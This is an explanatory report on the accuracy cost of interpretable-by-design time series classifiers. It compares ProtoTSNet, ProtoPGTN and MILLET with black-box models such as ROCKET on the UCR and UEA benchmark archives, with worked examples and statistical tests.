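# The accuracy cost of interpretable-by-design time series classifiers

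## What is being compared, and on which benchmarks

Time series classification is the task of giving one label from a fixed list to a series of measurements taken in order. For example, a program might label a short sound recording of a heart "normal" or "abnormal". The program learns from recordings that people have already labelled, and its accuracy is the share of unseen recordings that it labels correctly. Other inputs include accelerometer traces from a smartwatch, the electricity use of household appliances, brain signals, and the outlines of leaves converted into sequences.

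Some classifiers produce an explanation as they make a prediction. Others give only a label, so anyone who wants an explanation has to reconstruct one afterwards. People in medicine and industry often want an explanation, and the question is how much accuracy they lose by using the first kind of classifier.

A series with d channels and T time steps is a table of d × T numbers, and a classifier is a function that assigns each such table to one of C classes. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has several. The heart example exists as a public dataset called Heartbeat. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) lists it with 204 training and 205 test recordings, each a sound spectrogram with 61 channels and 405 time steps.

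### What counts as interpretable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. When a published time series classifier is a black box, it is usually because the model is too complicated for anyone to follow how it gets from input to label.

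A post-hoc explained model is trained without any interpretability constraint and explained afterwards with a separate method. Some of these methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, which often takes more than a hundred runs of the model per explanation, according to Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*. Class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the weights of a network's last layer to score each time point, takes much less computation. However, it only works on networks that average their features over time just before the final layer, as Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*.

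An interpretable-by-design, or ante-hoc, model computes its explanation as part of the prediction. Class activation mapping (CAM) comes close to this when the final layer is linear, because classifying the average of the time points then gives the same scores as classifying every time point and averaging the results. Early and colleagues follow the usual convention and call CAM post-hoc, because the original model does not output the scores for individual time points.

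Interpretability also comes in degrees. Weaker explanations show only where in the series the evidence lies. Early and colleagues' own models give each time point a score for or against each class, so a doctor could see which half-second of a recording counted towards "abnormal", but not which of its features mattered. Rudin criticises explanations of this kind with an example from image recognition, in which the heat maps explaining the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

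A stronger explanation shows which pattern the model matched. *ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) compares stretches of a new series with prototypical parts, which are stretches of training series kept as references. The explanation has the form "this piece resembles that piece", and a person can check the pair by eye. But a neural network computes the resemblance in its own internal coordinates, and that step is opaque.

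At the far end, a person can follow the whole calculation, as with a small decision tree over summary statistics. Catch22, a published feature set, reduces each series to 22 such statistics, which its makers originally fed to a single tree. Size matters as much as type, because a person can read a tree with six splits but not a forest of five hundred trees, even if each tree is readable on its own. Małkus and colleagues count a classifier based on shapelets (short subsequences whose presence helps tell the classes apart) as an ante-hoc method, but concede that the forest it uses for the final classification may make its explanations harder to understand.

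Any figure for the accuracy lost by making a classifier interpretable applies only to a particular degree of interpretability. Losing two points of accuracy may be easier to justify for a complete, checkable rule than for a heat map.

### The two archives

Most of the evidence comes from two public collections. One is the UCR archive, which the University of California, Riverside first released in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets. It grew to 45 datasets, then to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018, according to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018). Many papers still use the 85-dataset version, while others use the 112 datasets in the 2018 version that have equal-length series and no missing values.

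The datasets vary widely in training set size, number of classes and series length. The tables in *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) include DiatomSizeReduction, with 16 training series, and Adiac, with 390 training series across 37 classes, or about ten per class. Series have 24 steps in MelbournePedestrian and 1,639 in CinCECGTorso. Large training sets are rare. When Dau and colleagues asked other researchers what they wanted from the 2018 release, one complained that the largest training set had only 8,000 series. The archivists had also rescaled most of the older series to zero mean and unit variance, which removes any information in a signal's absolute level, so a readable rule such as "the average is above 3" is no use on them.

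The multivariate counterpart is the UEA archive, which researchers at the University of East Anglia and Riverside released in 2018 with 30 datasets. Its range is wider still:

| Property | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Training series | 12 (StandWalkJump) | 25,000 (InsectWingbeat) |
| Channels | 2 (several datasets) | 1,345 (DuckDuckGeese) |
| Length in time steps | 8 (PenDigits) | 17,984 (EigenWorms) |
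| Classes | 2 (several datasets) | 39 (PhonemeSpectra) |

The length row covers only the 26 datasets whose series all have the same length. The other four have series of varying length, so some comparisons leave them out. In March 2026 Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 30 to 133 datasets and renamed it Multiverse, but only the original 30 have a long record of published results.

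Both archives supply a fixed training and test split for each dataset. Dau and colleagues defend this on grounds of reproducibility. If a second team runs a deterministic algorithm on the same split and gets a different number, it knows at once that something is wrong. In practice, some splits have changed. The 2015 release of the UCR archive accidentally swapped the training and test sets in fourteen datasets, and the 2018 release swapped them back. The UEA dataset ERing has 30 test series in the original description, *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018), and 270 in the 2026 listing.

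Some test sets are also tiny. StandWalkJump and AtrialFibrillation have 15 test series each, so one additional error lowers accuracy by 6.7 points. A gap of that size on either dataset is almost no evidence that one classifier is better than another.

### The usual black boxes

Three black boxes turn up repeatedly as the standard that interpretable models have to meet.

*ROCKET* (2019) introduced a method that slides 10,000 random filters along the series and trains a linear model on their responses. Each filter yields two features, its highest response and the proportion of its responses that are positive. The linear model therefore works with 20,000 features, according to *MINIROCKET* (2020), which describes a faster successor. No one can make sense of 20,000 weights on random filters, so this model is a black box even though linear models are generally considered readable.

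InceptionTime averages the outputs of five convolutional networks that have the same design but start training from different random weights. It is an especially useful baseline here because some interpretable models use the same network as their backbone, so they can be compared with it while little else changes.

HIVE-COTE 2 (HC2) is a large, slow ensemble of four classifiers, which use intervals of the series, counts of recurring symbolic "words", ROCKET-style filters and shapelets respectively. In *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) ran the leading algorithms on the 112 equal-length UCR datasets, then ran the best of each type on 30 new ones. HC2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra, a descendant of ROCKET, were significantly more accurate than the other algorithms tested on both collections.

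### Measuring the cost

The accuracy gap on a dataset is the comparison model's accuracy minus the interpretable model's, in percentage points. If a black box scores 78% on Heartbeat and an interpretable model scores 75%, the gap is 3 points. The gap is negative when the interpretable model is more accurate.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warned against simply averaging accuracy across datasets, because accuracies from unrelated problems may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh all the others. He recommended ranking the methods on each dataset instead. The most accurate method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2 and so on, with ties sharing the average of their places. A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks over all datasets, and lower is better.

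The two summaries can point in opposite directions, as in this invented case with three datasets:

| Dataset | Interpretable model (%) | Black box (%) | Gap (points) | Rank, interpretable | Rank, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 90 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 84 | 83 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 90 | +30 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 78.3 | 87.7 | +9.3 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

By mean accuracy, interpretability costs more than nine points. By average rank, the interpretable model is the better of the two.

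Average rank and mean accuracy can also favour different classifiers in published results. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues collected published accuracies for six classifiers on 25 UEA datasets. ConvTran, a transformer network, has the best average rank, 2.62, but the accuracies in the same table average 71.4% for ConvTran and 74.0% for HC2. About two thirds of that difference comes from one dataset, EthanolConcentration, where HC2 scores 77.2% and ConvTran 36.1%. Ranks discard the size of an accuracy loss, which is what this report is trying to measure, and a single dataset can dominate a mean. Where a paper reports them, the differences on each dataset are more informative than either summary.

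Researchers usually put a significance test on top of the ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi test supplies a threshold, the critical difference, and treats two methods as different only if their average ranks lie at least that far apart:

CD = q · sqrt( k(k+1) / (6N) )

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is a constant from a table. At the usual 5% level, q is 1.960 for two methods, 2.569 for four and 3.031 for eight. Demšar's worked example compares four versions of a decision-tree learner on 14 datasets, which gives a CD of 1.25. The best version has an average rank of 1.964 and the worst 3.143, a difference of 1.18. The Nemenyi test therefore finds no significant difference between any pair, although the Friedman test found that the four do not all perform equally.

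With eight methods, the formula gives a CD of 0.93 on the 128 UCR datasets, 1.14 on the older set of 85, and 1.92 on the 30 UEA datasets. An interpretable model can therefore trail a black box by almost two places in average rank on the UEA archive without the difference being statistically significant. Such a result is weak evidence that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. Comparing more methods raises the threshold further.

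Dau and colleagues no longer use the Nemenyi test for such comparisons. They compare methods in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which partly accounts for the size of the differences, and apply Holm's correction for the number of tests. A team led by Min-Ling Zhang argued in December 2025 that tests on average ranks can contradict common sense, according to *Pairwise statistical comparisons of multiple algorithms* from the research news service AlphaGalileo. Older tests remain common in the literature, and the choice of comparator and test protocol can also change the measured accuracy cost.

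### Two expectations

Many researchers assume that interpretable-by-design classifiers will be less accurate. Małkus and colleagues write that black boxes and post-hoc explained models "naturally have accuracy advantages" because explainability requirements don't restrict them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, once illustrated the idea with a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

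She argues that a *necessary* trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 inputs. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came when the team could read the models, find errors in the data and reprocess it.

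It is unclear how far this carries over to time series. Rudin makes her claim most firmly for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age. The 212th value of a heart recording has no such fixed meaning, because the event that matters may come earlier or later. In this respect, a raw series is more like an image than a table of personal data. Rudin's claim about images is weaker. She says that deep learning has brought major gains there, and that some forms of interpretability can be built into the models without losing accuracy. Her grid example also depends on people improving the data between rounds. The archives hold the data fixed, so results on them cannot show that benefit.

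One part of the disagreement has a mathematical answer. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability and treat it simply as a restriction. Let H be all the models that a learner may choose from, and H_I the subset that someone judges interpretable. A learner that picks the best fit to the training data from H can always pick a member of H_I if that happens to fit best. Its lowest training error is therefore no higher than the lowest training error within H_I:

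min over H of training error ≤ min over H_I of training error

The constraint can never improve the best training fit, but it can improve accuracy on new data. Suppose the free learner fits 100% of its training series and gets 80% of the test set right, while the restricted one fits 95% and gets 84%. The accuracy gap is then −4 points, in the restricted learner's favor. This can happen when the free learner has fitted chance patterns in a small training set. With plenty of data that advantage fades, and any remaining gap comes from what the interpretable models cannot express. There may be no such gap, since according to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

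The inequality holds only if H_I lies inside H and the learner finds the best fit. Few published comparisons meet both conditions. A shapelet classifier is not a restricted version of ROCKET, and training rarely finds the best fit a neural network could achieve. In such comparisons either model may fit better, even on the training data, so the size and sign of the accuracy gap have to be measured experimentally.

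## ProtoTSNet: a prototype network against seven other classifiers on 30 datasets

In November 2025 Małkus and colleagues compared their interpretable-by-design network, ProtoTSNet, with seven other classifiers on all 30 datasets of the UEA archive. Two of the seven are also interpretable by design, three are networks with post-hoc explanations, and two have no explanations. One team ran all eight classifiers on the same splits, so their accuracies can be compared more directly than figures from separate papers.

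### From a series to a label

ProtoTSNet adapts ProtoPNet, a 2019 image classifier that explains a label by pointing to similar patches in training images. The colour channels of an image normally belong together, but the channels of a time series may come from loosely related sensors, and some may contain nothing but noise. ProtoTSNet therefore keeps the channels partly separate at first and combines them later. A prediction takes five steps:

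1. The network makes l copies of the series, normally 32, and sets some randomly chosen channels to zero in each. Every copy keeps ⌊r·d⌋ of the d channels, where r is a setting between 0 and 1 called the reception parameter. With 10 channels and r = 0.5, each copy keeps 5.
2. Each copy goes through its own small convolutional encoder, which has no connection to the other encoders and outputs one new series of the original length.
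3. A mixing layer (a 1×1 convolution) takes weighted sums of the l new series at each time step, producing l mixed series. Information from different copies meets here for the first time.
4. The network slides each prototype, a block of l series and L time steps, along the mixed series. At every position it computes the squared distance D between the prototype and the stretch beneath it. It converts D into a similarity and keeps the highest value: sim = max over positions of log( (D + 1) / (D + ε) ), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
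5. A linear layer multiplies each prototype's similarity by one weight per class and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity rises steeply near an exact match, so one very close match can outweigh several loose ones. With natural logarithms and ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 1 and 6 give similarities of 9.2, 0.69 and 0.15.

Keeping only the maximum similarity loses information about how often the pattern occurs. A heart recording with one abnormal beat and another with twenty could get the same similarity to an "abnormal beat" prototype. This is a handicap when the classes differ in how often a pattern appears rather than in whether it is present.

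### One prediction in small numbers

Suppose a recording has three channels, A, B and C, and four time steps, and the network has two encoders instead of 32. With r = 0.75, each encoder receives two channels. Encoder 1 happens to get A and B, and encoder 2 gets B and C. A mixing layer then combines their outputs, which are invented and shown below, into two mixed series. The first is encoder 1's output unchanged, and the second is the average of the two encoders' outputs.

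| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 (A and B) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Encoder 2 (B and C) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed series 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed series 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

There are two prototypes, each two steps long. The "normal" prototype has the values 2, 2 in the first mixed series and 1, 1 in the second. The "abnormal" prototype has 0, 0 and 2, 2. Sliding them along gives these squared distances:

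| Prototype | Steps 1–2 | Steps 2–3 | Steps 3–4 | Similarity at the best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 1 | 6 | log(2/1) = 0.69 |
| Abnormal | 6 | 9 | 8 | log(7/6) = 0.15 |

Before training, the final layer gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, "normal" scores 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.62 and "abnormal" scores 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.69 = −0.19. The network predicts "normal", with the explanation that steps 2–3 of this recording resemble a specific stretch of one normal training recording.

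The mixing weights also give each channel an importance score. For every mixed series, the network adds up the weights of the encoders that received the channel, then sums the absolute values of these totals across all the mixed series. Channel A scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, B scores 1 + 1 = 2, and C scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. B scores highest partly because the random draw sent it to both encoders. Małkus and colleagues warn that a large r can similarly inflate the scores, since each encoder then handles many channels together. The scores describe the whole model, so they cannot show which channel mattered for one patient.

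### Training, and how readable the result is

For the first 50 passes through the data, ProtoTSNet trains its encoder without any prototypes, teaching it to compress and reconstruct each series. It then adds prototypes with random values and adjusts them to the frozen encoder.

The main training then runs for four cycles. In each cycle, the whole network first learns to classify the training series, while extra terms in the objective pull every series towards at least one prototype of its own class and away from prototypes of other classes. Projection then replaces each prototype with the encoded form of the nearest stretch of a real training series. Finally, the last layer trains alone, with a penalty on negative weights that encourages the model to rely on resemblance ("this looks like class 1") more than on its absence ("this does not look like class 2").

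Projection lets a person look at a prototype, which would otherwise be a block of numbers that matches no actual recording. It can also reduce accuracy, because it moves the prototypes away from where training had just placed them to classify well. Only the last layer can then be adjusted to compensate.

Małkus and colleagues first tested ProtoTSNet on artificial data with four classes and three channels, one of them irrelevant. Only the first 40 of 100 time steps carried information about the class, and the rest were random. The model labelled every test series correctly and gave the irrelevant channel a low importance score. Every prototype covered some of the informative steps, but the one for class 3 also covered many of the random ones, so a highlighted segment can include time steps that are irrelevant to the class.

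On real data, ProtoTSNet's explanations are often harder to read than "this piece resembles that piece". It uses ten prototypes per class, which makes 390 for the 39 classes of PhonemeSpectra. On 10 of the 30 datasets, including Heartbeat, cross-validation selected prototypes as long as the entire series, so the explanations compare whole recordings instead of pieces. On DuckDuckGeese, a bird-call dataset, cross-validation selected prototypes about three time steps long that span all 1,345 channels.

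In one experiment, simplifying ProtoTSNet's explanations lowers its accuracy. On Libras, a dataset of 15 hand movements from Brazilian sign language, ProtoTSNet reaches 90.1% accuracy with ten prototypes per class and 88.3% with two. Raising the penalty on negative weights then lowers accuracy to 85.6% and finally 85.2%, by which point nearly all the negative weights have disappeared. The easiest version to read is 4.9 points less accurate than the standard one, and comparisons with ROCKET do not include this difference.

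Even with two prototypes per class, the prototype most similar to a test series can belong to the wrong class. Małkus and colleagues counted how often it belonged to the correct one. The median over the 15 classes was 90%, but the figure was 40% for class 7 and 8% for class 2, so the best match for a class 2 series was nearly always a movement from a different class.

Other prototype networks also have an opaque encoder. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) introduces a newer one, PDFTime, and states that its prototypes explain how features lead to a decision, but that the extraction of those features "remains implicit".

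### The seven competitors

The two other ante-hoc classifiers are PETSC and a shapelet classifier. PETSC converts each series into a string of symbols and searches the string for frequent patterns. The shapelet classifier samples subsequences at random from single channels, measures how well each series matches them, and gives the results to a rotation forest, an ensemble of decision trees. Neither is a strong case of interpretability here, because the shapelet classifier relies on a forest and PETSC can explain its predictions only on univariate data.

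MTEX-CNN, XCM and LITEMVTime are the networks explained post hoc. MTEX-CNN filters each channel separately and then filters all channels together over time, while XCM does both in parallel branches. For both networks, Grad-CAM highlights the important channels and time steps by using gradients to estimate which parts of the network's intermediate output raised the score of a class. LITEMVTime is a lighter convolutional network, and CAM scores each time step in the input.

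The remaining two are ROCKET and TapNet. TapNet also classifies with the help of prototypes, but Małkus and colleagues count it as non-explainable.

The ProtoTSNet study reran every competitor with the original code and settings, apart from two changes. For MTEX-CNN, it used an implementation by the XCM team. PETSC's original procedure chose settings using the test data, so the study chose them by cross-validation on the training data instead. The study left out LAXCAT, an attention-based network that is interpretable by design, because LAXCAT's authors had published neither the code nor the exact preprocessing.

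ProtoTSNet received more tuning than most of the other classifiers, which probably favours it a little. For every dataset, Małkus and colleagues searched 20 combinations of reception parameter and prototype length by five-fold cross-validation.

### Accuracy on the 30 datasets

The ranks below are from Małkus and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from the accuracies they report for each dataset. A positive gap means the competitor is more accurate than ProtoTSNet. ProtoTSNet's average rank is 3.90.

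| Competitor | Explanation | Average rank | Shared datasets | Mean gap | Median gap | ProtoTSNet wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | None | 2.73 | 26 | +5.7 | +3.1 | 6 / 1 / 19 |
| LITEMVTime | Post-hoc | 3.03 | 29 | +2.9 | +2.0 | 7 / 1 / 21 |
| TapNet | None | 4.33 | 30 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 15 / 1 / 14 |
| Shapelets | Ante-hoc | 4.43 | 25 | +1.7 | +0.3 | 11 / 1 / 13 |
| PETSC | Ante-hoc | 5.30 | 25 | −2.1 | −1.5 | 15 / 0 / 10 |
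| MTEX-CNN | Post-hoc | 5.73 | 30 | −6.5 | −3.9 | 23 / 1 / 6 |
| XCM | Post-hoc | 6.00 | 30 | −10.7 | −5.8 | 27 / 0 / 3 |

ProtoTSNet's average rank is 1.17 places behind ROCKET's and 0.87 behind LITEMVTime's. Neither difference is significant, because both are below the Nemenyi critical difference of 1.92. Most of ProtoTSNet's leads are also below that threshold, including those over PETSC (1.40) and MTEX-CNN (1.83). The only classifier it beats significantly is XCM.

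ROCKET nevertheless wins 19 of the 25 datasets on which it and ProtoTSNet differ. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on those accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.013 for this comparison on its own. Holm's correction for all seven comparisons with ProtoTSNet raises it to roughly 0.07, just above the usual cut-off. For LITEMVTime the uncorrected p-value is about 0.10. There is therefore fairly good evidence that ROCKET is more accurate than ProtoTSNet, though it misses the cut-off, and weaker evidence that LITEMVTime is.

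The mean accuracy gap between ROCKET and ProtoTSNet depends a lot on a few datasets. ROCKET leads by 51.9 points on EigenWorms, which has the longest series in the archive, and by 39.3 on Handwriting, which has 26 classes. Excluding these two lowers the mean gap from 5.7 points to 2.3. On AtrialFibrillation, ROCKET labels only one of the 15 test series correctly and trails by 26.6 points. Excluding only the two datasets with 15 test series each raises the mean gap to 6.5 points. The median gap of about 3 points better describes a typical dataset, but someone classifying very long series would be right to worry about the mean.

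LITEMVTime's mean advantage is spread even less evenly across the datasets. The Handwriting dataset alone accounts for half of it, and ProtoTSNet is 28.9 points more accurate than LITEMVTime on LSST, a dataset of astronomical light curves.

Małkus and colleagues describe ProtoTSNet as the best of the ante-hoc classifiers. It ranks first among them only because the shapelet classifier exceeded its computing budget on five datasets and failed runs were placed last. On the 25 datasets that the shapelet classifier completed, it is ahead of ProtoTSNet on mean and median. Małkus and colleagues also state at one point that ProtoTSNet ranks best among the post-hoc explained methods, but their table ranks LITEMVTime higher.

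Two of the three post-hoc explained networks, MTEX-CNN and XCM, rank below every ante-hoc model, which is the reverse of what is usually expected. This is probably partly because both networks are also constrained for the sake of explanation. Grad-CAM can separate channels from time steps only if the network has a suitable architecture, so both networks filter channels individually. The third network, LITEMVTime, has CAM scores that cover only time steps, and it does much better.

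XCM's results may also understate what it can do. Małkus and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracies of XCM and MTEX-CNN. On ERing, a gesture dataset with six classes, their XCM run scores 20.6%, close to the 17% expected from guessing, while each of the other seven methods scores at least 82%. A training failure explains that score better than a limit of the architecture does. The comparison still shows that explaining a model post hoc doesn't guarantee good accuracy, but it is poor evidence that ante-hoc models are generally more accurate than post-hoc explained ones.

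The black-box side has a gap of its own, since HC2 and the newer descendants of ROCKET are missing from the experiment.

### What the encoder and the pretraining contribute

Małkus and colleagues also ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a model to see what they contribute. They tested four versions, using either the grouped encoder or an ordinary one in which all channels mix from the start, each with and without pretraining. The mean accuracies are calculated from their results on the 30 datasets.

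| Encoder | Pretraining | Average rank | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Yes | 1.90 | 69.7 |
| Ordinary | No | 2.33 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 2.43 | 68.3 |
| Grouped | No | 3.03 | 68.0 |

The grouped encoder makes the channel importance scores possible, so comparing it with an ordinary encoder gives a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost for that part of the explanation. Without pretraining, grouping lowers mean accuracy by 1.1 points. With pretraining, the grouped encoder is slightly more accurate than the ordinary encoder, whether or not the ordinary one is pretrained. Małkus and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the encoder to represent every channel equally well, which doesn't help classification unless the mixing layer can later reduce the influence of some groups. The only significant difference is between the grouped encoder with pretraining and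 the grouped encoder without it.

All four versions used the settings that cross-validation had chosen for the full model, which gives the full model an advantage. EigenWorms is one exception to the average. On that dataset, the ordinary encoder without pretraining reaches 57.7% and the full model 38.9%. Even 57.7% is 33 points below ROCKET's score, so the grouped encoder can account for only part of the full model's gap to ROCKET.

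The ablation keeps the prototype layer in every version, so it cannot show how accurate the same encoder would be with an ordinary classification layer instead.

### ProtoPGTN, and the cost of the prototype layer itself

Huang, Guo and Luk (2025) did make that comparison for a different prototype network, *ProtoPGTN*. It uses a gated transformer network, in which one transformer relates time steps, another relates channels, and a learned gate weights their outputs. The network then compresses the combined output into a vector of 128 numbers and compares it with five prototypes per class.

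Huang and colleagues' prototypes offer a weaker explanation than ProtoTSNet's. Each prototype is a vector of 128 numbers, and the network measures its cosine similarity to a vector representing the entire series. The network never compares shorter stretches, which saves a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues illustrate the prototypes with short windows from single channels, such as steps 30 to 60 of channel 5. These illustrations may help a reader, but the score used for the prediction doesn't measure how similar those windows are.

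In *ProtoPGTN* (2025), Huang and colleagues ran tests on 165 datasets, 130 univariate and 35 multivariate. The main interpretable competitor was ProtoPLSTM, a 2022 prototype network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. It was built to detect falls from wearable sensors, so they had to modify its code to use it on other data. The paper's averages cover only 51 of the datasets: 21 multivariate ones, on which every model produced a usable result, and the 30 univariate ones that the paper lists individually.

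| Model | Multivariate mean, 21 datasets (%) | Univariate mean, 30 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPGTN | 67.7 | 77.0 |
| ProtoPLSTM | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| TimesNet (black box) | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Zerveas transformer (black box) | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| Plain three-layer network | 5.9 | 76.5 |

ProtoPGTN is clearly more accurate than ProtoPLSTM on the univariate datasets, winning on 24 of 30. The two are about equally accurate on the multivariate datasets. Huang and colleagues count 19 wins for ProtoPGTN and 10 for ProtoPLSTM, but 11 of the 19 are on datasets where ProtoPLSTM failed to run. On the datasets where both ran, ProtoPLSTM won ten, ProtoPGTN won eight and they tied on six.

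The accuracy gap to the black boxes is 9 to 10 points on multivariate data. For TimesNet, it is 9.3 points across all 35 datasets, and TimesNet is more accurate on 33 of them. The gap is only 1.5 to 3.5 points on univariate data, but that may be because the black boxes are weak there. A plain three-layer network comes within half a point of ProtoPGTN and about two points of TimesNet, which Huang and colleagues treat as close to an upper bound.

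The two papers share 27 UEA datasets, and combining their results gives another reason to doubt that upper bound. On these datasets, ProtoTSNet's average accuracy is 8.6 points higher than ProtoPGTN's and within 0.1 points of TimesNet's. The experiments differ in tuning and training, so small differences mean little. But 8.6 points is a large difference between two prototype networks, and it suggests that much of ProtoPGTN's deficit comes from its particular design and training rather than from the use of prototypes.

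Some of the numbers also look wrong. The plain network scores 0% on Heartbeat, most likely because of a software fault, since Heartbeat has only two classes and reversing the network's answers would make them all correct. ProtoPGTN, ProtoPLSTM and a simplified version of ProtoPLSTM all score exactly 72.20% on Heartbeat and 33.33% on both AtrialFibrillation and StandWalkJump, which have three classes each. We would expect identical scores like these if the networks gave every series the same label. ProtoTSNet scores 72.0%, 33.3% and 34.7% on the same three datasets, so it may have learned little more from them.

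In the most informative comparison, Huang and colleagues changed only one component, replacing the prototype layer with an ordinary linear layer that classified the output of the same two transformers. Mean accuracy over the 35 multivariate datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.35%, a gap of 4.1 points. The median gap was 1.6 points. The version without prototypes was more accurate on 20 datasets, less accurate on 11 and equal on four.

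Again a few datasets account for most of the loss. Removing the prototypes from the gated transformer raises accuracy by 34.7 points on Blink, 33.0 on PEMS-SF and 29.4 on Libras, but lowers it by 11 to 18 points on three datasets of vehicle vibrations on asphalt. On Libras, ProtoTSNet scores 90.1% with prototypes, while the gated transformer scores 83.3% without them. A prototype layer can therefore greatly reduce one network's accuracy on a dataset where another prototype network does well.

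## MILLET and SEA-Net: the same network with and without a built-in explanation

When Huang and colleagues added a prototype layer to a network that worked without one, mean accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Early and colleagues made a similar change to three networks, and accuracy rose slightly across 85 UCR datasets. Their method, MILLET, keeps a network's layers up to the last stage and changes how that stage combines information across time, so that every time point gets a score for or against each class. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on how a built-in explanation affects accuracy, although Early and colleagues also made a few smaller changes at the same time.

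Rehman and Mondal (2026) later shrank MILLET to a tenth of its size in *SEA-Net*. They attributed the accuracy they lost on the UCR archive to the smaller size, not to their network's design.

### From averaging to scoring each time point

A convolutional network turns each time point into a list of numbers (its embedding) that describes the series around that point. MILLET's networks use 128 numbers per point, so a series of 500 points becomes a 500 × 128 table. The network then reduces this table to one score per class.

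The usual method is global average pooling, in which the network averages the 500 embeddings and applies a linear layer to the result. The average has no time index, so the network produces no score for any individual step. Averaging also gives every step the same weight. In a series of 1,008 steps, an event that lasts 36 steps makes up 3.6% of the average, and the network can only compensate by giving those steps unusually large embeddings.

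Multiple instance learning is a way of learning about the members of a group when only the group has a label. The group is a "bag" and its members are "instances". In the original two-class version, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance and negative otherwise. A heart recording fits this well, since a doctor may label the whole recording "abnormal" without marking the abnormal beat.

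Early and colleagues treat the series as the bag and each time point as an instance. They drop the rule that one positive instance decides the label, but require the model to score every time point as part of its prediction and to account for the order of the time points. Individual time points have no labels, so the network learns to score them only through training to predict the label of the whole series from those scores.

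MILLET has four ways of doing this. In the formulas below, z_j is the embedding of time point j, t is the number of time points, and W and b are the weights and constants of the linear layer. Three of the methods also use an attention weight a_j between 0 and 1, which a small extra network computes from z_j. The attention weights do not have to add up to 1.

| Pooling | Class scores for the series | Explanation at time point j |
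|---|---|---|
| Global average | W · (1/t) Σ z_j + b | None |
| Attention | W · (1/t) Σ a_j z_j + b | a_j |
| Instance | (1/t) Σ (W z_j + b) | W z_j + b |
| Additive | (1/t) Σ (W a_j z_j + b) | a_j (W a_j z_j + b) |
| Conjunctive | (1/t) Σ a_j (W z_j + b) | a_j (W z_j + b) |

Attention pooling gives the weakest explanation, because the attention weight a_j is the same for all classes. The weight can show that a beat is important, but not that it is evidence for "abnormal". In conjunctive pooling, which Early and colleagues proposed, a time point has a large effect only if its attention weight and class score are both large.

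### Conjunctive pooling on four time points

Suppose a heart recording has four time points and the second contains an abnormal beat. The linear layer gives each point the scores below, and the attention network gives the second point a high weight. The numbers are invented.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "normal" | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
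| Score for "abnormal" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Weighted score, "normal" | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.075 |
| Weighted score, "abnormal" | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 |

The network predicts "abnormal" with attention but "normal" without it, because the three ordinary points then outweigh the abnormal one. The network averages the numbers in the last two rows to get its answer, and the same numbers are the explanation, so a reader can see that point 2 counted for "abnormal" and against "normal".

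### Why the built-in explanation need not cost anything

The five formulas describe only three different classifiers. As with CAM, a linear layer gives the same result before or after the averaging, so instance pooling produces the same class scores as global average pooling, with the same number of parameters. For the same reason, attention and additive pooling produce the same class scores as each other. Conjunctive pooling differs from these two only in multiplying the constants b by the average attention weight.

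If the attention network gives every point the same weight, the three methods that use it reduce to average pooling, apart from a scale factor that the linear layer can undo. A network with conjunctive pooling can therefore represent every classifier that the same network can represent with average pooling, and others too. Dziugaite and colleagues analysed the opposite case, in which the interpretable models are a subset of all the models available. The interpretable network here can still lose accuracy if it overfits or trains badly, but not because it can represent fewer classifiers.

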